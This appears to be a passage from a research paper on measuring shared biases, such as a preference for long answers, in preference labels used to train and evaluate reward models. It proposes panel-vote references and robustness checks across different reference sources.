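A bias shared by the reference and natural labels is harder to handle. If both favour long answers, they agree on the affected pairs, so the measured error rate is too low and models that learned the bias get inflated scores. An audit by people with the same bias would not find it. The best protection is to include pairs with a checkable answer, such as the Berlin pair or code that can be run against tests. But these pairs are mostly clear cases, so results on them may not hold for open questions where both answers are acceptable.

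For open questions, the split in a panel's votes can replace the single correct label. If 70% of a panel prefers the shorter answer on a certain kind of pair and the natural labels favour it only 50% of the time, the source of those labels favours longer answers by 20 percentage points more than the panel does. This comparison doesn't require deciding which individual labels are wrong. Each reference label for training is then drawn at random from the panel's votes, and the random flips are applied to those draws. Like the Bradley–Terry formula, this method treats minority preferences as legitimate variation. It needs enough votes for each kind of pair, not for each pair, so a few votes on each of several hundred pairs would be enough.

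Researchers should also report results with and without the contested pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs in which participants had called one option much better, because those labels were more consistent. This filter is sensible for scoring models, but applying it to the training data would remove the close pairs, where margin-dependent errors concentrate, and make the natural labels look cleaner than they are.

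Finally, researchers can run the analysis twice with different references, such as the crowdworker majority and expert judgement. If a method's share of surviving gain is similar under both, the choice between them does not affect the conclusion. If the share changes a lot, the conclusion depends on whose preferences the model should learn, and a larger audit would not settle that question.
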